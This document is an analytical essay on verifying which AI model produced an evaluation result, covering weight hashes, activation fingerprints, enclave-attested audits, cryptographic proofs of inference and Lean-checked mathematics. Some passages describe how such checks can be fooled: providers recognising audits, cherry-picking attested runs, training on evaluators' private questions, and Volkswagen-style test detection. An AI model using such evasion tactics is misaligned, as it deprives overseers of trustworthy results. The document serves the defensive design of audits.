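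Hashing takes very little computing, so it is practical for models of any size. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at the usual precision, and an ordinary server can hash that in well under an hour. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so developers of closed models could publish hashes as well.

Most evaluators of closed models can't check a hash of the weights because they never hold the file. They send prompts to the developer's servers and cannot tell which file is running there. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the safeguards or the harness, so the developer should hash those separately. Comparing two hashes shows whether something changed, but not whether the change was trivial or a complete replacement.

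*TOPLOC* describes a way to fingerprint a model's computation. The provider saves a compact record of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and someone who has the weights can recompute it. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without false alarms. It would suit an auditor who has the weights and wants to check what ran on someone else's machines.

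### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which software it loaded. This is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used it to run a test in which the developer and the auditor did not have to trust each other:

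1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. Both parties check the chip's signature to confirm that the key came from a genuine enclave.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
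5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

The last step closes the gap between the model tested and the model released, which the Llama 4 case exposed.

Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated this with a quantised 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced fewer than 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. The 21.7-fold difference given in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

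Newer GPUs have their own secure modes, which add much less overhead. Cai and colleagues ran another 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100 GPU with and without the secure mode. The secure mode reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. A slowdown that small is a poor reason for a developer to refuse, although larger models need several GPUs working together, which neither demonstration covered.

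Attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer. Users have to rely on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Researchers have broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' chips so readers can choose which manufacturer to trust, but then a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model or the questions.

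The model in their demonstration also had to be quantised to fit. An enclave can prove that the quantised version came from the full one, but not that the two perform equally well. In their tests, the quantised version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, while the full version scored 58.9%.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof for each response, showing that the committed weights give that output. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and in far less time than it took to create. A developer who used a different model would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

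Until recently, these proofs were too slow for most uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

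The largest model in these demonstrations is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system used for that demonstration. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to process the same text. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 95 times. Solberg says that each FlashProve proof covers only one token by default.

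At Sable's prices, proving one 4,096-token answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would cost about $13 and take five hours on one GPU. That is affordable for an important claim. A single agent run of 50 million tokens would cost around $780 and take 13 days, even if it could be divided into 4,096-token pieces. An agent that relies on a long context needs much longer pieces, and the longest Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.

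The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary software rounds numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, so the proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A proof about the whole-number version therefore applies to the released model only if the company serves that version to customers.

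Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. Song argues that the common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, would make far more than half of it wrong. The largest model that Song reports a full proof time for has 0.6 billion parameters, and that proof took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run, on a model with 70 billion parameters.

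| Method | Cost | Largest model in these tests | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes per audit (Mei and colleagues) | 31 billion parameters, or 72 billion for the weaker methods that Cai and colleagues tried | That the provider did not recognise the audit |
| Hash of the model file | Less than an hour of computing | No practical limit | That the hashed file is the one in use |
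| Secure hardware | Under 3% of output on a busy GPU; about 48 times the GPU price on an ordinary processor | 8 billion | The chip's manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 93 times the normal running time | About 400 billion | The proof software, and that customers get the whole-number version |

### What these methods cannot show

All four methods check only which model produced an output. They don't show whether the questions measured anything useful, whether the answer key was right, or whether the evaluator got the model's best performance. A model that got a perfect score by memorising the answers in training would still pass every identity check.

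Attested results also don't show what the developer left out. A developer could run an attested test 20 times and publish only the best result, and the signature on that result would be genuine. To prevent this, the enclave would have to record every run in the public log before anyone knew the score. The checker would also need to know that the developer had not run the same questions elsewhere first.

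### Why evaluators need privacy too

Most proposals for secure testing aim to protect the developer's secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator's matter as much. They describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The evaluator wants to know how the model was designed and trained, while the developer wants to be sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, which may involve watching the test.

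When an evaluator sends private questions to a developer's servers, the developer can record them and train its next model on them. Some companies promise not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. Because of this risk, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

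The methods need protection as well as the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the case of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

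There are two reasonable objections to secret tests. Other people can't easily criticise them, and a developer that knows the method can help the evaluator get better results. Anthropic made the second point in 2023, after reading ARC's audit of one of its models. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could check the quality of evaluators, and that developers could offer more information about the model without seeing the test. The second reply seems right to me on independence, but evaluators would still have to rediscover things the developer already knows, and most are short of time.

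Schnabl and colleagues' enclave is promising because it hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. A neutral third party could do the same with less technology, if both sides trusted it. Either arrangement would also make private tests easier to repeat, since a second evaluator could rerun the questions without anyone handing them over.

### Results that anyone can check

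Some outputs can be checked without knowing who ran the test or which model produced them. For example, if a model gives the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer.

Mathematical proofs can work this way if they are written in a form a computer can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

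Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A reader can download the proof code and run it without trusting OpenAI, the model or any reviewer. The reader also needs to check that the code contains no placeholders for missing steps and no unusual assumptions. A mathematician must then compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This comparison is usually far less work than checking the whole argument.

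The other 55%, or roughly 400 papers, need people to read them. Lean catches mistakes like a sign error, unless the error is in the theorem statement. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not an error rate, since nobody could have read all the papers in a day.

Checking a proof can establish that the theorem is true, but not how the model came to prove it. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The 372 problems are therefore about 9% of those it tried. Both that percentage and what we know about the amount of human help rely on OpenAI's account, and a checker would need the transcripts to confirm them.
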